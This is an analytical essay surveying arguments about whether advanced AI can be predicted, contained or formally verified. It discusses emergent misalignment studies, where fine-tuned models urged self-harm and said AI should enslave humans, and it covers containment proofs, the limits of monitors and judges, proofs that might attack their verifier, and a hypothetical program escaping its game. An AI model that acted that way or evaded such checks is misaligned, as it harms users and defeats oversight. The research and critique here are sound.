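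Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability with Bayesian surprise, which is the distance between what an observer believed before seeing something and what she believes afterwards. Let $h$ range over the hypotheses she is considering and let $m$ be the move she sees. The surprise, in bits, is

$$S(m) = \sum_h P(h \mid m)\,\log_2 \frac{P(h \mid m)}{P(h)}.$$

Suppose she is playing an anonymous opponent online and thinks it equally likely that she faces a strong chess engine or a program that moves at random. There are 20 legal moves. Her opponent plays a good one, which she would expect from the engine with probability 0.45 and from the random program with probability 0.05. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is facing the engine rises from 0.5 to

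$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.45}{0.5 \times 0.45 + 0.5 \times 0.05} = 0.9,$$

and the surprise is

$$0.9\,\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\,\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.76 - 0.23 = 0.53 \text{ bits}.$$

If the move had made her certain that it was the engine, the surprise would have been exactly 1 bit.

Now suppose she is already certain that the opponent moves at random. She will guess its next move correctly only one time in 20, which is as bad as a forecast can get. But she learns nothing about the opponent from any move, so $P(h \mid m) = P(h)$ and the Bayesian surprise is always zero. This is a problem for Yampolskiy's suggestion, because the formula measures how much an observer learns, while he defined unpredictability in terms of foreseeing a system's specific actions. The formula is still useful and separates Deep Blue from RandomBlue rather well.

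He also offers a rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system. That can't be right in general either, because a program less competent than a person could still be hard to predict if it searches a region of possibilities that people handle badly. Yudkowsky (2015) makes this point in *Cognitive uncontainability*, and thinks it explains most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things.

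Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain. A novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but she knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. Even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can't surprise people, since they can play perfectly too, but this holds only if the player can do nothing except make moves in the game. Yudkowsky imagines a tic-tac-toe program that turns its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent.

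In the strong form of unpredictability, people wouldn't recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it in advance. Someone from the 11th century would understand cooling a house with river water, but she wouldn't see from a sketch of an air conditioner why it should work, because she doesn't know the physics. Bayesian surprise doesn't apply here, since a hypothesis that never occurred to the observer has no prior probability to update.

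### Does predicting a decision require the ability to make it?

Yampolskiy offers a proof that nobody can predict a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. The proof, which his survey with Brcic marked as not rigorous, is short enough to set out in full:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
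3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The proof's first step is fine, but because his definition requires consistent prediction, the proof assumes a person who predicts every decision correctly. So even if the rest of the proof works, it shows only that this person must get at least one prediction wrong, which could be one in a million.

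Step 2 doesn't account for how long a prediction takes. Suppose a person needs a month to work out what Deep Blue will play in a certain position. She could play the same move in correspondence chess, but in a game with a clock she would have run out of time weeks earlier, so she can predict the decision without being able to make it soon enough to use it. In principle, anyone who can do arithmetic could even predict a neural network's output by carrying out its computation by hand. For a network with billions of weights this would take far longer than a lifetime, so the method is useless in practice, but it shows that prediction doesn't require any insight that the system has.

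A computer makes the same trick practical, which is why step 3 fails. People who cheat at online chess run an engine on their phones and play whatever it recommends, so their moves match the engine's, but this doesn't make them as good at chess as the engine. Similarly, an engineer with a copy of a system can predict its decisions by giving the copy the same input and reading its output, without needing to be clever.

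One could save the proof by requiring that the person predict unaided and at least as fast as the system decides. Steps 2 and 3 then become much more plausible, at least for decisions where the system does something no person would have thought of. But the proof then concludes only that people can't do in their heads what a system does better than any of them, which is nearly true by definition. That conclusion also matters less, because engineers have computers. Alternatively, one could allow aids and say that the engineer and her copy together are as smart as the superintelligence. That may be true, but it doesn't contradict step 4, which is about people on their own.

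Step 4 has a smaller gap, because a system can be smarter than a person overall and still make some of the same decisions. For example, most people can predict what a superintelligence would answer if asked for the sum of two and two.

*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* tries to repair the argument by replacing "smart" with a more definite measure, how good an agent's model of its environment is. It argues that an agent acts well in a complicated environment only if it has a good model of that environment, so a more intelligent agent has a better model. To predict a more intelligent agent A, a less intelligent agent B would need its worse model to reproduce the results of A's better one, which the essay takes to be a contradiction.

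This is clearer than Yampolskiy's version but fails at a similar point. B may have a worse model of the world in general and a perfectly good model of A. The essay considers the objection that B could use a simpler or faster algorithm, and replies that intelligent agents are under pressure to be fast and efficient, so A will probably be less wasteful than B, and that artificial networks are already much faster than people. Both points are reasonable, but they concern what is likely, all else being equal, and a proof by contradiction can't rest on that. They also don't address the case of an engineer who runs a copy of A, since the copy already contains all of A's modelling.

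In an essay for an AI contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum claim that no intelligent system can know with certainty how its own deliberation will turn out before it has deliberated. If a simple procedure could predict whether the system would do something harmful, the system could run that procedure on itself and skip the deliberation. They conclude that no such procedure exists.

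They don't prove the first claim and admit they have no argument for it from first principles, but it is somewhat plausible. If weighing the reasons settles the matter, then a quick way of knowing the answer in advance would be a quick way of weighing the reasons. The weak point is the requirement that the procedure be simpler than the system. They concede that an outsider with detailed knowledge of someone's brain might predict whether she will have pasta or ratatouille for dinner, using much more computation than she needs to decide. A developer with more computing power than the model uses is in the same position as that outsider. If the argument works, it only makes it unlikely that a forecast could always be right while using less computation than the system.

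I would put what is left of all this as follows — or rather, three things seem to survive the objections.

People can't routinely foresee a system's moves by thinking about the problem themselves when the system finds good moves they would not have found. Deep Blue's programmers gave up that ability when they built a program that played better than they did. The designer of such a system therefore has to approve it without knowing everything it will do, which Yampolskiy quotes as Vinge's Principle. An engineer who runs a copy of the system learns only what it will do, which may not help much. If the action is to run 40,000 lines of unfamiliar code, she can know every character in advance and still have no idea what will happen when it runs.

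### Where unpredictability comes from

A gap in ability is only one reason someone might fail to predict a system, and for current systems it often isn't the main one.

Some processes can't be predicted without computing every step. Yudkowsky gives an example of one that can, a coin that someone turns over once a minute, starting from heads. We can tell that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without imagining each turn, because an even number of turns always brings back heads. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that many processes have no such shortcut, and called them computationally irreducible. His standard examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's colour from the colours of the cell directly above it and that cell's neighbours. For some rules, he holds, the only way to find the thousandth row is to compute the 999 rows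 before it.

Yampolskiy cites computational irreducibility as support for unpredictability, along with Rice's theorem, which limits general methods for deciding what programs do. But someone who can run an irreducible process beforehand, and faster than it happens, can still predict it. A language model's developer can do both, though if the model's computation is irreducible, she has to run it to learn the answer.

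An observer may not need every detail to predict a system. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, whom Yampolskiy quotes, studied cellular automata by coarse-graining them, or grouping neighbouring cells into blocks and following the blocks. They found that some irreducible processes become predictable at this level, and a few even have shortcuts. The blocks follow their own rule, which reproduces the large-scale pattern and ignores the rest. But the coarse description may omit what the observer cares about. For example, a forecast that a coding agent will finish its task by Friday is of little use to someone who wants to know whether it will delete the backups.

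The random choice among likely next fragments of text is a much more mundane source of unpredictability. If a language model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3, nobody can say which will come out, however well they understand the network. But anyone with white-box access can read both probabilities, and the developer can remove the randomness by always taking the likelier fragment or by fixing the sequence of random numbers. The randomness matters because an early choice affects everything the model generates afterwards. An agent may end up with a completely different plan depending on which file it happens to open first.

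The environment is the hardest source of unpredictability to remove. A copy of a system predicts what the system will do only if it gets the same input, and for an agent that reads web pages, receives email and negotiates with other agents, that input hasn't been written yet. Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, also cited in Yampolskiy's review, observe that some behaviours of complex AI agents appear only through interaction with the world and with other agents. An engineer who could perfectly predict such an agent's response to any given inbox still wouldn't know what it will do next Tuesday, mostly because she can't predict what input it will get. She would have the same difficulty with a simple system such as a thermostat, but there she would have only two possible actions to consider.

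These sources of unpredictability call for different remedies. A faster computer helps with an irreducible computation but doesn't help predict what will arrive in the inbox. Turning off sampling makes a model's output repeatable, but the model is still just as capable of making a move nobody thought of.

### What stays predictable about a stronger agent

Yampolskiy's review fairly presents the views of people who disagreed with Vinge that the future beyond superhuman machines is unknowable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought several things could be predicted with reasonable confidence. A superintelligence would start to colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several agents competed, economic rationality would explain part of their behaviour. People can also influence what these systems value, because people will create them. Bostrom inferred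 that the world would probably settle into one of a fairly small number of states, each the best possible according to some plausible set of values.

The physicist Michael Nielsen thought it ridiculous to claim that no useful predictions were possible, and suggested starting with what the laws of physics exclude. Yampolskiy quotes a similar argument that people know the rules of chemistry well enough to be confident that even an arbitrarily smart agent won't turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents.

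Arbital adds that one can sometimes predict an agent's methods without knowing its goals. Someone who found an alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that the cables carry power efficiently, without knowing what the power is for. Energy and materials are useful for almost any purpose. Yampolskiy himself accepts that sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on intermediate goals such as acquiring these resources, and concludes that people can make some predictions about the systems they design.

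These forecasts differ a lot in how much we can conclude from them. Nielsen's exclusions depend only on physics, but they leave open nearly everything people worry about. Bostrom's forecast that the world will come to embody some set of values is far more informative once someone specifies the values, which the forecast itself doesn't do.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise this problem for any attempt to predict a system from its goals. They consider three things that a system's "goal" might be. It might be a summary of what the system tends to do, as when we say rabbits want carrots because they eat them, but then we have to know the behaviour before we can know the goal. It might be something that engineers write into the system. That would solve the problem, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard it as a fantasy for the systems most likely to become very capable. Or it might be something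 the system acquired in training. They imagine a robot that is trained to find the red square in a maze and learns to prefer red floors. When it is released into the world with a pot of red paint, it paints the floor red.

Deep Blue was a case of the second kind, since its programmers wrote down what counts as winning. Nobody writes down a large neural network's goal, so the passenger's confidence about reaching the airport doesn't automatically carry over. His only evidence of where the driver was going would be that every trip he had seen the driver make was to an airport.

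This is a good objection to inferring behaviour from an assumed goal. It's less persuasive as a reason to think prediction is hopeless, because people also forecast behaviour from track records without determining the goal, though the accuracy of those forecasts has to be measured.

### Forecasting success on a single task

People usually measure a model's ability by its average score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that this average is of little help in predicting whether the model will get the next question right. For example, DeepSeek's R1 model scored 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition. Someone who knows only that score has to predict the same chance of success on the easiest problem as on the hardest.

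They instead describe each question by what it demands. They wrote 18 rubrics for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and the ability to tell relevant information from irrelevant. Each rubric grades a question from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. They then ran 15 language models on the questions. For each model, they trained a small statistical program, called an assessor, to predict success or failure on a question from its demand levels and a score for how hard its answer is to guess.

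For example, if a model's levels on four abilities are (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question requires (0, 4, 1, 0), the forecast is that the model will fail. The question requires level 4 on the second ability, and the model is only at level 2.

The researchers scored the forecasts by AUROC, which is the probability that the assessor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question that the model got right than to one that it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On new questions from familiar tasks, the average across the models, weighted toward the more accurate ones, was 0.84. It was 0.81 when the researchers withheld entire tasks from the assessor's training, and 0.75 when they withheld entire benchmarks.

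The forecasts were also well calibrated, meaning that when the assessor gave a 70% chance of success, the model succeeded about 70% of the time. The typical gap between predicted and actual success rates was about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and about 4 points on unfamiliar benchmarks.

The assessor is small, and training it for one model takes four seconds on an ordinary laptop processor. Zhou and colleagues compared it with a language model of 8 billion weights that they had trained for 300 hours to make the same forecasts from the text of the question. The two did equally well on familiar tasks, and the assessor did better on unfamiliar ones. So the assessor can forecast fairly well which questions GPT-4o will answer, even though it can't answer any of them itself. This doesn't contradict Yampolskiy's conclusion, which is about specific actions, because the assessor doesn't predict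 what GPT-4o will write.

Stronger models were not harder to forecast either. The assessor scored 0.88 for GPT-4o and only 0.79 for Babbage, a much older and weaker model that got about 10% of the questions right. This evidence is limited, though. The researchers think the assessor scored lower on weak models partly because the set had few questions easy enough for them, and its scores fell most for reasoning models when the benchmarks were new. They attribute this drop mainly to a shortage of very hard questions and of varied training data, which is plausible but untested.

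All 15 models are now old, and current ones would find most of these questions easy. *Nature* published the work in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*, but the figures above come from the 2025 version. The larger limitation is that the assessor cannot reliably predict a single result. With an AUROC of 0.84, it ranks a success and a failure in the wrong order about one time in six. It would be very useful to a bank choosing which of a thousand documents a person should check, but not to someone who has to know whether one particular document is right.

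### Effects of training that nobody expected

The assessor works because new questions make similar demands to old ones. It is less useful when training changes a model in a way nobody thought to test for.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took language models that had already had ordinary safety training and fine-tuned them, or trained them further on a small, specialised set of examples. The examples answered programming requests with code that contained security flaws. One would expect this to produce models that write insecure code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, reports that the models also encouraged users to harm themselves, stated that AI should enslave humans and made extremely sexist remarks, in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. It was strongest in GPT-4o and, among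 models with public weights, in Qwen-Coder-32B.

Before publishing, the team described the experiment to experts without revealing the outcome and asked them to predict it. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, their responses showed that the result was highly unexpected. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people "did not expect the result to be found" and that he knew of no theory or conceptual argument that had predicted this kind of generalisation.

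Evans called it a "little survey", so it can't support a precise claim about what the field believed. It is still better evidence than most anecdotes about surprising AI, because the experts made their forecasts before seeing the results. They failed to foresee what a routine procedure would do to a model that was less capable than they were in most respects. This kind of unpredictability has little to do with Vinge, since the model hadn't outwitted them.

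Later work suggests that the effect also occurs with other datasets. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises studies that produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. One study produced the effect by training only a rank-1 adapter, an add-on that changes a layer of the network in about the simplest way possible.

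There is some dispute about how much of this behavior counts as emergent misalignment. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* considers a model that has learned to give risky financial advice. If the model answers "What is your wish?" with a risky investment tip, it has applied its training too broadly, which is ordinary overfitting. The post would call it emergent misalignment only if the model started to show anti-human values on every subject. A test that counts both behaviors will overstate how much the model's character has changed. Still, the surveyed experts did not expect emergent misalignment even in this narrower sense.

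Researchers have since made progress on predicting emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity on a set of test prompts before any narrow fine-tuning. From that activity alone, they could predict to some extent how well aligned the model's answers to particular prompts would be after fine-tuning. The misalignment varied across questions, and some of that variation apparently stemmed from the original model.

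Zhang and colleagues knew what they were looking for and had fine-tuned models to learn from, so their work does not show that the 2025 result was predictable all along. Once it is known that fine-tuning can have this effect, predicting which questions will produce the worst answers is much easier than predicting the effect itself would have been. Still, their result is a reason not to treat the surprise as evidence that prediction is impossible. In 2025 nobody had a method for foreseeing this effect, and a year later there was a partial one. It is unknown whether the next unexpected effect will resemble this one enough for the method to catch it.

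### The same question, asked again

A model often has several possible behaviours, though the forecasts so far all treat it as having one. A language model asked the same question thirty times, for example, may give several different answers. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a model's error comes from this variation.

They split error into two parts,

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

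Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with four options 100 times, picking the right option in 70 runs and each of the three wrong ones in 10. Under the Brier score, one of the error measures the researchers used, each run that picks a wrong option has an error of 2, so the average error is 0.6. The squared bias is $0.3^2 + 3 \times 0.1^2 = 0.12$, which leaves 0.48 for the variance, so the error-incoherence is $0.48 / 0.6 = 80\%$. A model that picks the same wrong option in all 100 runs has an average error of 2 and an error-incoherence of 0, so its answers are perfectly predictable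 even though they are always wrong.

The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The clearest finding was that when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions on a question, more of their error came from variance.

Harder questions tend to prompt longer reasoning, so a link between longer reasoning and incoherence could be due to difficulty alone. But when the runs for each question were divided at the median length, the longer runs were considerably more incoherent than the shorter ones, although about equally accurate. Differences between questions therefore can't be the whole explanation. This doesn't show that the extra reasoning causes the incoherence, since a model may also reason for longer because its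 reasoning has already gone wrong.

Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion weights, made fewer errors on easy and hard questions alike. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the researchers describe the second trend as noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that networks learn the right goal sooner than they learn to pursue it consistently.

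Error-incoherence can rise even as a model becomes more predictable. Suppose the model in the multiple-choice example improves, so that it is right in 90 runs out of 100 and splits the other 10 evenly among the wrong options. Its error falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and its variance from 0.48 to about 0.19. Its next answer is now much easier to predict, but its error-incoherence has risen from 80% to 93%. The measure describes the kind of mistakes that remain, not how often the model will do something unexpected.

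If a model fails because it is pursuing the wrong goal, someone who identifies that goal can predict the next failure, but this doesn't work when the failures are inconsistent and no goal explains them. In one example, when asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every run. Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a misaligned goal.

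That is a large extrapolation from multiple-choice questions and models that developers have since replaced. The researchers say it also depends on the training objective being much the same as the intended one, as they believe it was in their tasks. Where developers reward the wrong thing, the researchers worry that bias will come to dominate, because more capable models will get better at what they were rewarded for.

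Averaging several independent answers reduces scatter. It divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged. With ten answers, the variance in the first example drops from 0.48 to 0.048 and the error-incoherence from 80% to about 29%. Experiments with o4-mini, averaging up to 32 answers at a time, confirmed the pattern. Giving models a larger budget for reasoning also helped slightly, except with Sonnet 4. But averaging doesn't work for most actions, because an agent that has sent an email or deleted a database can't go back and repeat the decision to see what it would usually have done.

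## Unverifiability and the limits of proof

The operator of an agent that can delete a database would like to know in advance that it never will. A mathematical proof would be the strongest assurance, but two classical arguments limit what proofs can offer. The first is that nobody can be completely sure a proof is right, and the second is that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves safely.

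### Who checks the checker?

Yampolskiy takes the first argument from the mathematicians Cristian Calude, Elena Calude and Solomon Marcus. A person who checks a proof can make mistakes, so a second person has to check the first one's work, a third the second's, and so on. Eventually there are no more people to check, and everyone so far may have missed the same error. Using software to check proofs doesn't end the regress, because software has bugs. Yampolskiy cites estimates that range from 2.3 to 50 per thousand lines of code. A program that verifies itself doesn't help either, since a bug could make it pass its own check.

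His claim that more checking can always raise confidence in a proof is a little optimistic. Suppose five referees each miss a certain kind of error one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss it only once in 100,000 cases. But suppose that one time in a thousand the error is in a definition that all five learned from the same textbook and so don't question. Then they all miss it at least once in a thousand cases, and adding referees who used that textbook won't help.

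Yampolskiy extends the regress to AI by pointing out that an AI can serve as a verifier, and that no verifier can be fully verified. The argument is sound, but it applies equally to a pocket calculator, so it gives no reason to think AI is harder to verify than other software.

In practice, the doubt also shrinks quickly with each level of checking. Modern proof software separates finding a proof from checking it. Any program may search for the proof, however complicated or untrustworthy it is, as long as it writes out every step in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then confirms that each step follows one of the permitted rules. The kernel of HOL Light, a well-known proof system, has only about 400 lines, and experts have studied it for decades. The kernel stays the same size however long the proof is, so the amount of code that people have to trust doesn't grow with the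 system they want to verify.

At the lower of the two estimates, 400 lines would still contain about one bug. That estimate comes from ordinary software, which gets much less scrutiny than a kernel, and most bugs wouldn't cause a kernel to accept a false proof. Someone writing an honest proof is very unlikely to trigger one that would.

The regress matters most for AI when developers reward a system whenever the kernel accepts its proof, because training could then reinforce any trick that gets a false proof accepted. Yampolskiy asks whether a proof could contain an attack on the verifier that examines it. Checking the same proof with several independently written kernels is a good precaution. It doesn't provide certainty, but Yampolskiy himself thinks that probabilistic methods should provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for".

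### A checker for every program

The second argument would hold even if nobody ever made a mistake. It concerns semantic properties, which depend only on what a program does and not on how someone wrote it. "Never deletes a file" is semantic, while "has fewer than a hundred lines" is not. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Number all possible programs, and let $\varphi_x$ be the function that program number $x$ computes. Rice's theorem is that for any non-trivial semantic property $P$, no algorithm can decide membership of the set

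$$\{x : \varphi_x \in P\}.$$

No algorithm can correctly determine, for every program and in finite time, whether the program has the property.

The proof for safety is short. Let $T$ be a program that only does calculations, and let $I$ be an input for it. Now write a new program, $Q$, with two instructions:

1. Run $T$ on $I$ and ignore the result.
2. Delete every file on the computer.

If $T$ eventually stops, $Q$ goes on to the second instruction and deletes the files. If $T$ runs forever, $Q$ never gets that far and does no damage. So

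$$Q \text{ acts unsafely} \iff T \text{ halts on } I.$$

Suppose someone had a checker that could tell, for every program, whether it ever acts unsafely. To find out whether $T$ halts, she could write $Q$ and give it to the checker without running it. $T$ halts exactly when the checker's answer is "unsafe". She could do this for any $T$ and $I$, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no algorithm can do that, so the checker can't exist.

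The difficulty can arise even in tiny programs. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Let $T$ go through the even numbers and stop at the first exception. The resulting $Q$ could fit in a dozen lines, but nobody knows whether it would ever delete a file, because nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture.

Any sensible engineer would reject $Q$ anyway, because its last instruction is to delete everything. If programs could delete files only through one command, she could use a checker that rejects every program containing that command. This checker would catch every file-deleting program, but it would also reject programs that contain the command and never reach it. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always gives a correct answer, but it allows one that wrongly rejects some harmless programs or sometimes answers "don't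 know".

### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this argument to a machine far more intelligent than people. They imagine a function Harm($R$, $D$) that determines whether program $R$ would harm people if given the state of the world, $D$, as input. A second function, Control($R$, $D$), blocks $R$ if it would and runs it otherwise. They then construct a program, HaltHarm, that works like $Q$. It runs another program $T$ on an input $I$ and then does something harmful. An algorithm for Harm would therefore determine whether $T$ halts, so no such algorithm can exist. Assuming that a superintelligence could run any program a computer can run, they conclude that containing it is "incomputable".

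In their proof, the program $R$ is always HaltHarm and only its input changes, so choosing a single system doesn't automatically avoid the problem. If that system runs whatever code it finds and does something harmful when the code finishes, no algorithm can determine for every input whether it will do harm.

But the title claims more than the paper proves. Under the paper's definition, a machine is containable only if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". A strategy that blocks everything not shown to be safe might prevent all harm and still fail this test, because it would sometimes block something harmless. The proof therefore shows that no strategy can prevent all harm while allowing everything harmless. According to the paper, some small error rate will remain even in the best case, but those errors could all be on the cautious side.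 People would need to know how much useful work such a strategy would block, and computability theory can't tell them.

The proof also has little to do with superintelligence, since an ordinary smartphone can run arbitrary programs too. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a nuclear war, and that people sensibly use their phones anyway. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable because of what such a machine might be able and inclined to do, not because of the theorem.

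Busy beavers illustrate how hard it can be in practice to prove whether a program will stop. They are very simple abstract machines that run for as long as any machine with the same number of internal states can before stopping. The longest-running five-state machine known to stop ran for 47,176,870 steps. Around forty others seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining case and checked the result with proof software. This was possible even though no algorithm can find the busy beaver for every number of states. With six states, whether at least one machine stops depends on a problem that resembles a famous unsolved one in number theory.

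*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar leap, using the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system "will display undecidable and irreducible behavior". The theorems show that there are questions about such systems that no general method can answer. Whether these include a question that matters to an operator depends on the system and the question.

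### One proof about one program

The main objection to all these arguments is that designers only have to verify the program they want to use, not every possible program, and they can choose one for which a proof exists.

Alfonseca and colleagues consider this and reject it. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation) and would have the whole world as its input. But the choice of language is no obstacle, because programmers can write verifiable programs in a Turing-complete language even though it can also express programs that nobody can verify. For example, seL4, the core of an operating system, consists of roughly 10,000 lines of C, and its developers have a machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification.

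Yampolskiy cites Gerwin Klein, who led the seL4 verification, in support of unverifiability. Klein said that if you want a system with truly unexpected behaviour, you can't verify that it is safe, because you don't know what it will do. But when configured correctly, seL4 stops one application from altering another's memory, whatever the application does, and the proof of this doesn't involve predicting the application. An engineer can therefore prove a limit on a system whose behaviour she can't foresee, provided that something she understands enforces the limit.

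Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, build on the objection by proposing that developers start with parts that provably have the desired property and combine them only by operations that provably preserve it. Any system built this way has the property too. Developers would build safety into the architecture instead of training a model and then trying to determine whether it is safe.

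Melo and colleagues also want every system to be guaranteed to stop. Ordinary neural networks already are, since each layer performs a fixed number of arithmetic steps. In principle, one could check every output of a network with an $L$-bit input by running it on all $2^L$ inputs. For a prompt of a thousand eight-bit characters, that would take about $10^{2408}$ runs, so Melo and colleagues rightly call the problem decidable but intractable. An agent that calls a language model in a loop until the model's output indicates that the task is done might never stop. They suggest restoring the guarantee with a counter that ends the run after a fixed number of steps, or a penalty that grows over time until it exceeds any possible reward.

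However, they go too far when they state that guaranteed halting makes the system's other properties decidable. For example, a program could check whether a given number is an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, then output "delete everything" if it is and "do nothing" if it isn't. This program halts on every input, but nobody knows whether it would ever output "delete everything". Their conclusion also requires a limit on the size of the input. A network with a fixed input size has such a limit, but not every program that always halts does.

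Filtering outputs has been suggested as an easier alternative to checking every input. A program called a judge examines each output and replaces anything it rejects with a harmless default. This guarantees that the combined system meets the judge's criteria, whatever the model produces. The guarantee is easy to prove because all the difficulty is now in building the judge. If the output is computer code, for example, the judge has to determine whether running it is safe, and by Rice's theorem it can't do so perfectly for all code. To block every unsafe program, it would have to reject some safe ones.

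Melo and colleagues state that making alignment decidable doesn't make a system aligned. They refute the argument that Rice's theorem makes provably safe AI impossible, but they haven't shown that anyone can build a provable system as useful as current language models, and they leave applying their approach to such models to future work.

### Finite machines and machines that rewrite themselves

In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that restricting AI to finite machines that halt only moves the difficulty elsewhere. He relies on a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether the statement holds in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita treats these structures as possible hardware configurations.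 He accepts that exhaustive search could verify any particular finite system, though it might take impossibly long. In his view, this is not enough for a general AI, because its safety has to hold in whatever configuration it might have next.

This reply has the same gap as the containment argument. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out an algorithm that works for every statement, but many individual statements have proofs that cover all finite structures at once. For example, one can prove that a sorting program works for lists of every length by showing that it works for an empty list and that, if it works for lists of a given length, it also works for lists with one more item. So a certificate can cover infinitely many finite cases without an exhaustive search, if the designer has chosen a system regular enough for the proof to work.

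His argument about self-modification is more interesting. Let $\Phi$ be the rule by which a system rewrites itself, so that program $x$ becomes program $\Phi(x)$, and let $P$ be the safety property. He considers the set of programs whose safety status stays the same after one rewrite:

$$\{x : \varphi_x \in P \iff \varphi_{\Phi(x)} \in P\}.$$

Gumbau Mezquita shows that no algorithm can decide which programs keep their safety status when a rule rewrites them. The result assumes that the new program's behavior depends only on the old program's behavior, that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that a program that never produces output is unsafe both before and after the rewrite. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property. Counting a program that does nothing as unsafe is odd, but the same proof works if that program is safe both before and after.

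The theorem is correct, and it rules out a general test for whether a dangerous kind of self-modification will be harmless in a particular case. But Gumbau Mezquita concludes much more broadly that only systems that have stopped changing their behaviour can have lasting guarantees. A chatbot could rewrite itself every night to include new facts, while a fixed program it can't modify cuts every answer off at a hundred characters. Its behaviour would keep changing, yet we could prove that it would never produce a longer answer. The theorem doesn't apply here, because no rewrite can turn a compliant system into one that breaks the limit. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that restricting the permitted modifications can avoid his result, but the system then loses some capacity for self-improvement. Nobody knows how much a useful system would lose.

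He also revives the regress of verifiers, arguing that any supervisor good enough to check a general AI must itself be a general AI, and so needs a supervisor too. This would be true if a supervisor had to work out everything the system might do, but it can instead demand a proof and check it with a small kernel. Finding the proof may take great intelligence, but the system being checked can do that work. Gumbau Mezquita describes this arrangement elsewhere in the preprint and notes that it would prevent the system from taking any safe action whose proof was too long or too hard to find.

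A developer could also verify each new version before running it. His result about fixed finite systems allows this in principle, though each version could not run until the check was complete. His strongest result therefore concerns systems that rewrite themselves without restriction and start running before anyone has checked them, which is a good reason not to build such systems.

### The question a trusted system can't answer

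Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, derive a different kind of limit. They define three terms:

- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim. It may decline to answer.
- A system is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an *AGI* (artificial general intelligence) if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system also has some chance of solving it.

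They prove that no system can be all three. The simplest proof uses the same trick as Charlesworth's theorem. It involves a system $A$ that always gives the same output for the same input, and a program $G$ that queries $A$ on whether $G$ always stops, then runs forever if $A$ outputs "yes" and stops otherwise.

If $A$ answered "yes", $G$ would run forever and the answer would be false. So if $A$ is safe, it doesn't answer "yes", and $G$ stops. Anyone who trusts $A$ can use this reasoning to prove that $G$ stops, but $A$ can never answer "yes". A human can therefore solve a problem that $A$ can't, so $A$ isn't an AGI by the paper's definition.

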